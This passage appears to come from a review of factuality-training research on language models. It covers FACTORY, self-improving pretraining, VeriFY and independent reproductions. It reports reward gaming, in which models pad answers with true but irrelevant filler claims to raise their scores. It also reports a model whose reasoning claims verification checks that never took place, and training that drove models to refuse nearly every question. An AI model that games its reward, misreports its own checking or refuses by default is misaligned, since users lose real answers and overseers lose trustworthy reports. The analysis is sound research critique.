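The ablation also helps separate the effect of GRPO from that of the reward. The DPO pairs reflected only precision, so the fair comparison for DPO is GRPO with the precision-only reward. Against that version, DPO was 1.9 points lower in precision and 5.7 points lower in win rate, and it made 4.3 fewer supported claims. Adding the judge to the reward raised GRPO's win rate by another 10.9 points. Most of the difference in helpfulness between the main model and the DPO model therefore comes from the judge, and DPO was not tested with the same signal.

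The judge did not eliminate irrelevant claims. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this recipe and a tenth of the original training budget, 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt.

### FACTORY, a harder set of questions

In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier sets of long-answer questions had become too easy and had too many faulty prompts. Some of the faulty prompts they found in LongFact would reward a model for being evasive. "Who is Emilia Chico?" has no good answer, because she is not well known. Another prompt asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed. In FactBench-Hard, 16% of the prompts contain words such as "best" or "top" and call for opinions. Both collections are among the six test sets, so some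 of the scores above come from questions with nothing definite to check.

To build FACTORY, the researchers searched a large text collection for each Wikipedia title and had Llama models write questions from the resulting passages. They dropped questions that the models judged unanswerable from the passages or answered with a precision of 60% or more. Then 39 people revised or rejected the remaining questions, spending about five minutes on each. The final set has 10,156 prompts. One asks what difficulties Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team did in its league and cup matches.

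The hard part of FACTORY has 421 prompts on which Claude and GPT models reached a precision of only about 50%. To test it, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick the 20 most relevant passages for each prompt. People then checked the claims in 100 sentences from each model's answers on each prompt set, taking about 12 minutes per sentence. Precision was above 90% for most models on LongFact, about 85% on FactBench-Hard, about 75% on FACTORY as a whole and about 60% on its hard part.

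Chen and colleagues write in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that frontier models reach only about 40% precision on FACTORY. They seem to have swapped the shares of supported and unsupported claims, since the FACTORY researchers found that about 40% of claims on the hard part lacked support. The figure also does not fit models that answer from memory. DeepSeek-V3, for example, reached 22.3% that way in Chen and colleagues' own tests.

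Prompt selection also affects the scores. The researchers kept these 421 prompts because Claude and GPT models had failed on them once. Some of those failures were presumably due to chance, but the prompts are still biased against those two model families. The six models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

The prompts are hard partly because their subjects are obscure. The researchers broke 100 hard prompts into simpler requests, such as one for general information about each person or place in the question. Working from memory, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more precise on the simpler requests than on the original prompts, but still did worse than on older test sets. The models therefore lacked some of the basic facts, and had further trouble when a question required several specific facts together.

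Chen and colleagues' trained model improved most on the hard part of FACTORY. Its precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and its supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's 10.9. An 8-billion-parameter model is very unlikely to have learned twice as much as DeepSeek-V3 about obscure subjects, so it more likely surrounded the few specific facts it had learned with general ones that are easy to confirm. GPT-4o's comparisons of the answers fit this explanation but do not prove it. The trained model's win rate against the untrained model was 47.1% on this set, the only set on which it fell below half.

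### Reasoning or checking?

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label the strategies in the trained model's reasoning on 3,920 training questions. Common strategies included synthesis, summary, explanation, definition and comparison, whereas self-verification, exploration, calculation and backtracking are common in collections of reasoning about mathematics and code. By these labels, the model spends much of its reasoning planning and arranging what it will say.

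Some of the model's apparent checks may not be real. In the Bellevue example, its reasoning gives the hospital's address and adds that the information should be correct, "as I've verified it before", but no such check appears in the text. The model also writes that it will verify the hospital's history, then states the history without checking it. The hand-written examples contain similar phrases, so the model may be imitating the style of a check. When it writes its doubts, its earlier claims are still in context, as in the joint version of chain-of-verification.

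The reasoning could still be useful without any checking. If the findings on recall apply here, recalling related facts before writing makes it easier to produce the right one, and a first pass gives the model a chance to leave something out. Chen and colleagues say that their model uses its reasoning to double-check details and omits the ones it is unsure of. The Bellevue answer omits the doubtful details, but most of them never appear in its reasoning, so the model may have become less inclined to write them.

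Every trained model in the paper reasons before it answers, so the results do not show how much of the gain depends on the reasoning. Training a model with the same reward to answer directly would show this. The reward also does not depend on whether the reasoning is true, because VeriScore evaluates only the final answer. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues found that favouring reasoning without invented facts improves accuracy, so scoring the reasoning as well might help.

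The researchers also asked Llama 3.1 70B to rate how helpful each piece of reasoning was. It gave 9 out of 10 to the vast majority and 8 to the rest. They left this result out of the main paper because the model may have no reliable way to judge helpfulness.

### One small model and automatic judges

The training study uses only Llama 3.1 8B, which was a year old when the paper came out and had no reasoning training. Its starting precision was 45%, which left a lot of room to improve. The paper opens with the errors of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B but does not train either model, so it does not show that the method would repair a model that has already learned to reason about mathematics. When other researchers applied the same kind of reward, it helped Llama 3.1 8B but did little for two small Qwen3 models that already reason, according to *Only Say What You Know*.

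Chen and colleagues used different automatic judges for training and testing. In training, Llama 3.3 70B extracted and checked the claims, and a Llama model judged relevance. In the tests, VeriScore's original models produced the final factuality scores, and GPT-4o judged relevance. This makes it less likely that the trained model merely learned the quirks of one judge. But both versions of the factuality check share VeriScore's definition of a claim and its reliance on Google results, so the model may have learned to avoid true but obscure claims as well as false ones.

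Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked the trained model's answers by hand, and they give cost as the reason. A smaller check was feasible. At the pace of the FACTORY annotators, judging 100 sentences from each of the untrained, DPO and GRPO models would have taken about 60 hours. If the annotators had also marked whether each claim answered the question, the same sample would have shown how much of the added detail was padding.

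## Factuality signals in pretraining and trained self-checking

Chen and colleagues' reward scores the finished answers of an already pretrained model. Another FAIR team moved this kind of signal into pretraining. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) had a strong model judge the text that a much smaller model wrote as it trained on web pages. FAIR released the work in January 2026 and later expanded it with methods that train a model to reason and to judge its own output. Shehzaad Dhuliawala and Jason Weston worked on both this paper and chain-of-verification.

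### Why correction after pretraining may come too late

Developers usually add factuality and safety after pretraining. Tan and colleagues argue that the model's main patterns of behavior are set by then, and later training isn't guaranteed to remove them. Cleaner training text would not solve the problem, because a model trained on it can still hallucinate, as Kalai and colleagues also argue, and will not have learned to steer away from bad text when a user supplies it. Ordinary pretraining also teaches the model to predict one word at a time, while users need whole passages.

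The researchers call this a hypothesis. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuning results for Llama 2 70B suggest that some of the damage happens later.

### One training step

The full method has four steps:

1. Cut a document into chunks of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words each. The current chunk is the suffix and everything before it is the prefix.
2. Collect several ways to continue the prefix: the original suffix, a rewrite of it by the strong model, and continuations written by the model in training.
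3. Have the strong model judge them.
4. Update the model. In the main version, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring texts form a preference pair for DPO. In a simpler version, the model just learns to predict the winner word by word.

Early in training, the model writes poor continuations, so the judge usually picks the original suffix or the rewrite. As the model improves, the judge picks the model's text more often. DPO suits this mixture because it can learn from text that the model did not write.

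The factuality experiment used only part of this recipe. It had no rewriter, and the preference pairs came from 16 continuations that the model itself wrote. The judge used the original suffix as its reference. These pairs therefore resemble FLAME's, except that the model continues web pages instead of answering requests and writes new text at every step.

### How the factuality judge uses the human text

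The judge is GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. It receives the prefix, the human-written suffix and one continuation from the model being trained. The prompt describes the suffix as accurate, and the judge can also use its own knowledge. It labels the continuation as no hallucination (a reward of 1), possible hallucination (0.5) or definite hallucination (0).

Suppose a web page says that Ines Halvorsen, an invented geologist, trained in Oslo and mapped the Storfonn glacier in 1911, and the prefix ends after "Oslo". A continuation that dates the mapping to 1911 should score 1, and one that dates it to 1913 should score 0. A continuation about her years as a teacher in Bergen is harder to judge, because the human text doesn't mention Bergen and the judge has no other information about her. Under the prompt, only statements that are clearly false, self-contradictory or impossible get the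 worst label, so this claim would probably score 0.5 or even 1.

VeriScore treats an unsupported claim as a failure, whereas this judge gives it at least half credit. That is fairer to true but obscure statements, but it does little to discourage invented details about obscure people.

The wording of the prompt greatly affects how often GPT-4o finds hallucinations. Tan and colleagues tried five versions on continuations of 200 web passages. GPT-4o found definite hallucinations in 94% of the continuations with the strictest version and in 44% with the most lenient. The researchers chose the second most lenient.

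The reference text helps. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the human-written suffixes with a similar prompt but no reference, it found definite hallucinations in 21% of them, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. The researchers read the verdicts themselves and favoured GPT-4o's. When both models had the reference, they agreed about 73% of the time.

The reward adds a quality score to the factuality label. The judge compares every pair of continuations for coherence, and each continuation's quality score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With sixteen continuations, each prefix needs 120 comparisons and 16 factuality labels, or 136 verdicts. Over 2,000 training steps with 256 prefixes each, that comes to about 70 million verdicts. The researchers acknowledge that the method is slower than ordinary pretraining, but they expect growing computing power to make up for it. They also tried a scheme that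 needs less compute because it compares each continuation only with the original suffix. Factuality fell slightly, and the quality win rate dropped from 83.1% to 64.2%.

### What the 36.2% gain measures

The tests used a pretrained Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the smallest Llama 2 that Meta released. The researchers trained two copies further on SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web text, one with ordinary next-word prediction and the other with their method.

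| Measure | Starting model | More ordinary pretraining | Self-improving pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, scored with the training judge's prompt | 36.6 | 35.4 | 63.5 |
| Biographies, win rate | 50.0 | 48.9 | 69.3 |
| HaluEval dialogue, win rate | 50.0 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| HaluEval questions, win rate | 50.1 | 51.4 | 58.5 |
| HaluEval summaries, win rate | 50.0 | 61.5 | 84.7 |
| TruthfulQA, first multiple-choice score | 22.4 | 21.5 | 27.7 |
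| TruthfulQA, second multiple-choice score | 35.9 | 35.5 | 42.5 |
| Weighted average | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |

The 36.2% gain is the rise from 42.3 to 57.6, relative to 42.3. Relative to the copy that received more ordinary pretraining, the gain is 31%. Neither percentage means much, because the average mixes different kinds of score. It includes four win rates against the starting model, which therefore scores about 50 on them however factual it is.

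Tan and colleagues label the biography row FActScore, but they do not use the measure that Min and colleagues built. Instead, GPT-OSS-120B reads a Wikipedia passage and two answers, then picks the more faithful answer. It is instructed not to penalize an answer for being generic or leaving out details. The 69.3 is therefore not comparable with the FActScores of chain-of-verification or FLAME, and without a count of claims, readers cannot tell whether the model became more accurate or just vaguer.

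Outside the summaries, the largest gain was on the web text, but this result is also the most circular because the same judge and prompt produced the training reward. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with falsehoods, is the only test without an automatic judge. Its two scores rose by 5.3 and 6.6 points, which is better evidence of a modest real gain.

The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger and more knowledgeable model, for comparison. It roughly matched the trained small model on biographies (70.5) and TruthfulQA (28.2 and 44.2), but it won only 8% to 15% of the HaluEval comparisons against the starting model. It seems unlikely to be so much less factual than a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The HaluEval scores, which make up three of the seven measures, may reflect something else, such as how each model formats its answers.

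A copy trained on the quality reward alone scored 43.6 on the factuality average, no better than ordinary pretraining. The gain to 57.6 therefore depends on the factuality labels, not just on better prose. The score also rose with the number of continuations per prefix, from 46.2 with two to 56.9 with eight, and then levelled off.

### Training from scratch

Tan and colleagues also trained the same small model from random starting weights, but optimized it for safety and reported only quality and safety. The best version won 32.4% of quality comparisons against the ordinary pretrained model, while a standard model trained from scratch for as long won 1.3%. Whether the method improves factuality in a model trained from scratch remains untested.

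This leaves the argument about timing without a direct test. The factuality gain comes from a model that had already finished pretraining, when correction is supposed to be too late. A proper test would apply the same reward early in training one copy and late in training another, with equal compute, then put both through the usual fine-tuning to see whether the gain survives.

### Post-thinking

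The expanded paper adds a method called post-thinking, in which the model writes an answer, then a short critique of it, then a verdict. Depending on the task, the verdict is safe or unsafe, correct or incorrect, or the probability that the answer is right.

A small model can learn to critique its own text in two ways. In the first, a stronger model writes critiques of the small model's text, and the small model learns to imitate them. In the second, a program marks each answer, and the model is rewarded when its verdict matches the mark. Both use equal numbers of good and bad answers. Without this balance, a model trained on safety soon labelled almost everything safe, because most of its own text had become safe.

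For probabilities, the reward is 1 − (*c* − *r*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Overclaiming therefore lowers the average reward. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.76 for an output of 0.6, but only 0.60 for an output of 1.

The closest comparison with prompted self-verification used two copies of Qwen3 4B trained on mathematics problems. One copy learned only to solve the problems and was then prompted to rate its solutions. The other also learned to write critiques with probabilities. Each copy's score was how often it gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over four mathematics sets and one science set, the prompted copy scored 0.61 and the trained copy 0.84. The model had scored 0.67 before this training, so learning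 only to solve problems had made its self-ratings worse.

When both copies withheld answers they rated below 0.5, the trained copy was right on 82.8% of the answers it gave, compared with 78.6% for the other copy. The trained copy also gave low ratings to some unanswerable questions. In one problem, 9 of Haley's trees died in a typhoon, and the model had to work out how many more died than survived without being told how many she had. The model answered 9, then wrote in its critique that the total was missing and gave its answer a probability of 0.1.

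Tan and colleagues did not test post-thinking on biographies or other long factual answers, and there is reason to expect it to help less there. In its best mathematical critiques, the model substitutes the answer into the original equation, but a birth date can't be checked that way. The model can also still see its first answer while checking it, as in the joint version of chain-of-verification. In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned to judge its own mathematics, but its verdicts on graduate science questions were right 51.8% of the time, close to chance. On those questions, the model tended to compare the answer with its own guess.

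Post-thinking also doesn't repair a bad answer. A developer can withhold it, or sample several answers and keep the one with the best verdict. On MATH500, a set of competition math problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 60.9% right when it used its own verdicts to choose among eight answers. A majority vote over the same eight answers, which needs no critiques, got 63.1%. Weighting the votes by the verdicts raised this to 65.3%.

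Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether learning to judge answers also makes a model better at answering. They trained Qwen2.5 models either to solve mathematics problems or only to judge their own solutions. The two kinds of training led to similar accuracy, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge used about a quarter as many tokens. In the smallest model, training to solve problems raised the share of correct verdicts only from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training to judge raised it to 62.3%. This fits the Bellevue example, in which the reasoning refers to checks that never took place.

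### VeriFY: questioning an answer, then abstaining

VeriFY trains models to check their own answers to factual questions. In *Do I Really Know?*, a preprint from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on worked examples of self-questioning. They built each example from a question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with stored answers.

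Suppose a model is asked where Michael Bloomberg was born and first answers "New York". A stronger model then writes a verification question, perhaps "In which state was Bloomberg born?", and the first model answers "Massachusetts" without seeing its earlier answer. Given this exchange, it answers the original question again and says "Boston". A judge finds its two answers to the original question inconsistent, so the example ends in a refusal.

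Chain-of-verification would have tried to answer "Boston". VeriFY refuses to answer even when the second answer is right, so it can prevent errors but can't correct them. It also keeps only the examples in which the check worked, meaning that a right answer proved consistent or a wrong one did not. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time provides no usable examples.

Training on these examples could teach the model the false answers they contain, so Altinisik and colleagues leave the wrong stages in the text but exclude them from the loss. The model reads "New York" as context without being trained to write it. After training, the model writes the whole sequence in one pass. This takes much less compute than separate prompts, but the first answer is visible while the model answers the verification question, so the two are separated only in the training data.

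They compared VeriFY with two simpler methods. Knowledge probing trains a model to refuse questions it previously answered wrongly, much like Meta's Llama 3 procedure. With self-consistency, the model refuses when several of its sampled answers disagree. The table gives results on TriviaQA as percentages of all questions, except for the last column, F1, which combines the precision of the answers given with the share of questions the original model knew that the new one still answers.

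| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers lost to refusals | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 67.1 | 32.2 | – | – |
| Knowledge probing | 52.9 | 7.9 | 14.1 | 82.8 |
| Self-consistency | 54.9 | 6.9 | 12.1 | 85.2 |
| VeriFY | 60.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 79.9 | 14.8 | – | – |
| Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 88.5 |
| Self-consistency | 58.4 | 2.1 | 21.5 | 83.2 |
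| VeriFY | 75.0 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 90.3 |

VeriFY lost the fewest correct answers on both models and had the highest F1, although it left slightly more wrong answers than knowledge probing. On Gemma 2 9B, it was nearly tied with self-consistency (91.1 versus 90.4).

The trade-off between avoiding errors and losing correct answers varies by model. With Qwen2.5 7B, VeriFY reduced wrong answers by 22.4 percentage points and correct answers by 6.2 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced wrong answers by 4.7 points and correct answers by 4.9 points, so the user lost about one correct answer for every error avoided. Before VeriFY, Llama made fewer errors than Qwen and declined 5.3% of the questions, compared with 0.8% for Qwen. This may be because Meta had already trained Llama to refuse.

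Excluding wrong stages from the loss had mixed results. It cut wrong answers from 14.9% to 12.4% on Llama 3.2 3B, but the Qwen and Gemma models gave more wrong answers with it. They also gave more correct ones, so the exclusion mainly made those models answer more often.

Altinisik and colleagues report that training on TriviaQA alone also helps on other question sets. This evidence all comes from short questions, and VeriFY would need a way to check and remove individual claims before it could improve a longer answer such as a biography.

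### What small models can show

Because they used small models, Tan and colleagues could compare many versions of their reward and train a model from scratch, which would take far too much compute with a large model. These comparisons showed that the factuality labels mattered.

These results are much weaker evidence of how big the gain would be elsewhere. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 26.4% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge on which guessing gets 25%, and 27.9% after factuality training. A model that knows so little can improve by avoiding obvious mistakes. A large model makes fewer of them, and its remaining errors may be about obscure facts that the judge would miss.

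Two of these studies tested several model sizes, and in both the benefit shrank as the models grew. VeriFY's F1 lead over the better of the two simpler methods fell from 2.0 points to 0.7 between Gemma 2 2B and 9B, from 11.5 to 2.3 between Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, and from 3.4 to 1.8 between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the study by Chen, Wang and colleagues, training to judge raised the accuracy of verdicts by 16.7 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in the 3-billion and 5.0 in the 7-billion. The studies covered only a few sizes, all far smaller than leading models, so the trend may not continue.

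Self-improving pretraining also relies on a judge that has much broader knowledge than the model in training. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, has about 86 times as many parameters as the small Llama 2. A company training its largest model has no judge that far ahead of it, and its best existing model may share many of the new model's gaps in knowledge. The judge would then depend more heavily on the 100 or so words of human text it is given, which don't cover most of what the model might write.

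## Independent reproductions of the training methods

The papers introducing FLAME, the factual reasoning recipe and self-improving pretraining each tested their own method, and they used different base models and scoring. In an October 2026 preprint, Amatya and colleagues re-ran FLAME and the factual reasoning recipe, but not self-improving pretraining. They also re-ran FactAlign, KnowRL and FAITH, which come from outside Meta.

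Researchers first rebuilt each method in its original set-up as closely as they could, then applied all five to the same base model and ran the same tests on the resulting models. No method fully reproduced in its original set-up. On the shared tests, no method beat the base model by a statistically significant margin, except in two cases on long answers.

Meta had released the code and fine-tuning examples for the factual reasoning recipe but only the prompts for FLAME. The researchers wrote to all five author groups and had heard back only from the FAITH group when they finished the preprint. Meta's authors have therefore not yet explained any of the differences below.

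### FLAME: half the factual gain, and a loss of helpfulness

Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama 2 70B in four versions. The table shows the versions' FActScores on Min and colleagues' 183 biographies and their AlpacaEval win rates against the standard recipe, alongside the published figures.

| Llama 2 70B | FActScore, published | FActScore, re-run | Win rate, published | Win rate, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
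| Standard fine-tuning, no DPO | 44.7 | 53.9 | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| Standard recipe (with DPO) | 42.3 | 51.6 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| FLAME's fine-tuning, no DPO | 49.5 | 54.6 | – | 19.3% |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 54.2 | 51.2% | 37.7% |

The re-run FLAME model scored higher than the published one, but so did every other version, by 5 to 9 points. The gain over the standard recipe is a fairer test. It was 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6, and on 183 biographies a gain that small could be chance. On AlpacaFact, FLAME led the standard recipe by 2.5 points instead of 7.1. On Fava it scored 0.6 points below the standard recipe, whereas Lin and colleagues had found a lead of 6.0.

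The re-run reproduced the problem that FLAME was meant to solve. Ordinary DPO for helpfulness lowered the biography score by 2.3 points in the re-run and 2.4 in the original. FLAME's version of DPO lowered it by only 0.4. But skipping DPO would have given a score of 53.9, almost the same as FLAME's 54.2.

The claim that FLAME keeps the model helpful did not reproduce. The win rate was 37.7% over 805 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the drop from 51.2%. Correcting for the judge's preference for longer answers raised it only to 38.6%.

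OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 version that judged the original comparison, so the researchers used a newer one. This probably made little difference, because the new judge gave the plain fine-tuned model a win rate of 26.1%, close to the published 27.1%. The other substitutions are harder to rule out as causes of the different results. Meta's reward models were unavailable, so the fine-tuned model graded its own answers for helpfulness, and a reconstructed checker scored their facts against passages from an open search index. The researchers also left out the grading examples that Lin and colleagues had mixed into FLAME's fine-tuning data. The model was already less helpful after fine-tuning, winning only 19.3% of comparisons, compared with 26.1% for standard fine-tuning.

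Amatya and colleagues trained each version once, and they say one run with a new judge can't isolate the cause. FLAME took 547 of the 627 GPU-hours they used for the original set-ups.

### The factual reasoning recipe on a tenth of the training

Chen and colleagues at FAIR trained on a large cluster, while Amatya and colleagues had two or three GPUs for their reproduction. Amatya's group kept the base model (Llama 3.1 8B), fine-tuning examples, learning rate and four answers per prompt, and scaled down the rest of the setup.

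| | Published | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 4,000 | 3,706 |
| Training steps | About 3,700 | 400 |
| Weights that training changes | All | A small adapter |
| Processors for training | 40 | 2 or 3 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Training only the adapter saves memory, but it can limit how much the model's behaviour changes.

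In the reproduction, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, whereas Meta had reported a rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9, although it had risen in Meta's test. On AlpacaFact, precision rose by 2.8 points, compared with a published rise of 19.5 points, and the number of supported claims fell from 20.0 to 18.1.

These results can't refute Meta's because the model had barely learned to increase its reward. The average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80, while single batches fluctuated by up to 0.9. The model might have learned more in a longer run. Before scoring it, the researchers predicted a gain far below the published one.

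The re-run does show that the gains don't appear early in training or with little compute. It also leaves unexplained why the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which the 400-step limit did not affect, barely changed precision. In Meta's tests, fine-tuning alone raised precision by 10.9 points on average over six sets. With the same 3,000 examples, Amatya and colleagues' model went from 35.1% to 35.3% on biographies and from 61.8% to 61.6% on AlpacaFact. Either the adapter was too small to learn enough from the examples, or the published gain depends on some other part of Meta's set-up. Training all the weights on those examples and scoring the result with the same tests would help distinguish these explanations, and would take far less compute than the full recipe.

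Amatya and colleagues left the judge's vote, the part of the reward meant to keep answers helpful, out of their first run, so they trained again with the full reward. The two models scored within two points of each other on long answers. The judge preferred the second model's answers in about a third of cases, which added only 0.03 to the average reward. They found no measurable benefit from the vote under their budget. But they did not measure the re-run's win rate on AlpacaEval or a similar test, so it gives little evidence about whether the vote keeps answers helpful.

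### Refusals and one-word answers

Two of the other three methods, KnowRL and FAITH, made the models say much less, which a score for accuracy alone can hide.

KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so answering earns more on average than refusing only when the model has more than a 2/3 chance of being right. Four of the researchers' five runs ended with the model refusing nearly every question. The model that KnowRL's developers released reproduced the gain on SimpleQA, with accuracy rising from 2.0% to 5.7%, but only because that accuracy excludes refusals. The refusal rate rose from 10% to 93%, and the number of correct answers out of 500 fell from nine to two.

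FAITH was trained on short answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. FactAlign came closest to its published result. Its released model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than the model it started from. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training on a smaller model with only part of the original data, the score fell.

### One benchmark for all five methods

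For the shared comparison, the researchers used adapters to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with each method. They used VeriScore to score long answers to about 490 biography prompts and 248 AlpacaFact prompts, and GPT-4o to grade short answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions.

The next table gives the average number of claims per long answer and the precision in percent. In the columns headed "relevant", a claim counts as correct only if it is supported and addresses the prompt.

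| | Biographies: claims | Precision | Relevant | AlpacaFact: claims | Precision | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| Factual reasoning recipe | 25.4 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 25.4 | 62.4 | 47.1 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 33.1 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
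| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.7 |

Only two gains over the untrained model were significant, both on biographies. FAITH raised precision on relevant claims from 28.3% to 37.2%, but this is an artifact of near-empty answers, which contain 0.4 supported claims on average. Meta's factual reasoning recipe raised F1 from 32.5 to 34.2 with irrelevant claims removed, which Amatya and colleagues note is a small fraction of the published improvement.

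Even that gain depends on K, the number of supported claims that earns full recall. The researchers set K to 20 for biographies. If they had included the second run of Meta's recipe among the models that determine its value, K would have been 23, and at 23 the gain is no longer significant.

The benchmark could detect an F1 difference of 1.7 points, so it should have detected an effect as large as the published ones. However, it tested a reduced form of each method, with a smaller training budget than in the original paper, and the researchers trained each method once.

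For FLAME, the researchers reused the fine-tuning data from their 70B re-run, so the answers came from Llama 2 70B and from people, not from Llama 3.1 8B. Because FLAME's main idea is that a model should learn from its own answers, the shared benchmark is weak evidence against the method as Lin and colleagues designed it.

The starting model matters too. FLAME began from a pretrained Llama 2, while Meta had already put Llama 3.1 8B Instruct through fine-tuning and preference training that included refusal examples. Before Amatya and colleagues trained it, their model declined 81% of the SimpleQA questions, so there was less overconfidence left to correct.

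### Losses on short questions

The table below gives the percentage of short questions that each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined. FactAlign and KnowRL stayed within two percentage points of the untrained model's accuracy on both sets.

| | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 15.4 | 81.2 | 41.6 | 47.6 | 10.8 |
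| FLAME | 3.2 | 11.7 | 85.1 | 42.4 | 46.8 | 10.8 |
| Factual reasoning recipe | 5.2 | 53.4 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 80.1 | 2.9 |

Training with Meta's factual reasoning recipe cut the model's share of correct TruthfulQA answers from 41.6% to 23.1%. On SimpleQA, the model gave a few more correct answers, but its share of wrong answers rose from 15.4% to 53.4% because it attempted many questions that it had declined before the training.

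This had happened before reinforcement learning began. After fine-tuning alone, the model scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and declined 42% of SimpleQA questions. Reinforcement learning then corrected 38 wrong TruthfulQA answers and made 42 right ones wrong. The fine-tuning examples all show long answers that begin with written reasoning, and the model did not carry this over well to short questions. It used the required format in 83% of its biographies but in fewer than 1% of its TruthfulQA answers, and its SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the untrained model's.

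Chen and colleagues at FAIR tested their model only on prompts that call for long answers, so their results could not have revealed such a loss. The shortened reinforcement learning does not explain the loss, because it appears after fine-tuning on Meta's own examples. A fully trained model might recover, but nobody has published a test of one on these questions.

Training with FLAME caused no such harm. The model declined to answer slightly more SimpleQA questions and gave fewer wrong answers, while its share of correct answers stayed the same.

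### Claims that are true but beside the point

VeriScore counts supported claims in full even when they are irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues call these filler claims. They had a language model label the relevance of every claim and counted the irrelevant ones as failures. This lowered precision for the methods that write long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on AlpacaFact.

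One biography prompt asked about Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model trained with Meta's recipe wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type and named three well-known designers. The factual part of its reward was 0.93, even though the answer contained no facts about Suarez. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it switched to describing the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

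Longer training would not change how these rewards are calculated. A model that says only that it doesn't know who Suarez was makes no claims, so it earns 0 for factuality and at most 0.1 if the judge prefers its answer. Thirteen true statements about gardening earn 13/14, or 0.93. The answers about Suarez, Shaolin and Te Kanawa come from the run without the judge's vote, but the vote adds too little to change which answer wins. In the run that included the vote, the reward also rose with the number of filler claims. Chen and colleagues had noticed this drift toward filler in an early experiment and meant the vote to prevent it.

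It is less clear that the reward causes the padding. Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% to 46% of biographies from every method that answers at length, and Meta's recipe was at the low end of that range. On biographies, filtering reduced precision most for the untrained model, by 6.8 points, compared with 4.1 for the recipe. On AlpacaFact, the recipe lost the most, at 15.3 points. A short run in which the reward barely moved can show that the incentive exists, but not how far a fully trained model would follow it. Meta's ablation is better evidence that models do follow it, because the version with the detail term and no judge padded its answers.

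The count has problems besides relevance. VeriScore accepted bare song titles as supported claims in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith. In another biography, it counted "community leader" twice because the two extracted claims differed by one letter.

### How much the scores depend on the measuring

Amatya and colleagues also rescored the same answers, changing one part of the evaluation at a time. The evidence source had the largest effect. When they checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision dropped from 35% to 14%.

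Changing the evidence source also changed the ranking. FLAME and the factual reasoning recipe scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, significantly so for the recipe. The finding that no method beat the untrained model therefore depends partly on the use of web evidence. FLAME's developers used Wikipedia both to build the training pairs and to score the results, which may be one reason they reported a larger gain.

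Changing the recall target K shifts the scores by about as much as any gain claimed for a training method. The untrained model's F1 on biographies was 44.2 with K at 5 and 33.1 with K at 29, for the same answers. But the factual reasoning recipe stayed ahead of the untrained model at every value of K tested, so the choice of K distorts comparisons between papers much more than comparisons within one.

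Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge of short answers changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades. The untrained model's score rose from 41.6% to 46.6% and the trained model's from 23.1% to 29.4%, so the trained model still scored lower. When the researchers ran VeriScore's first step twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

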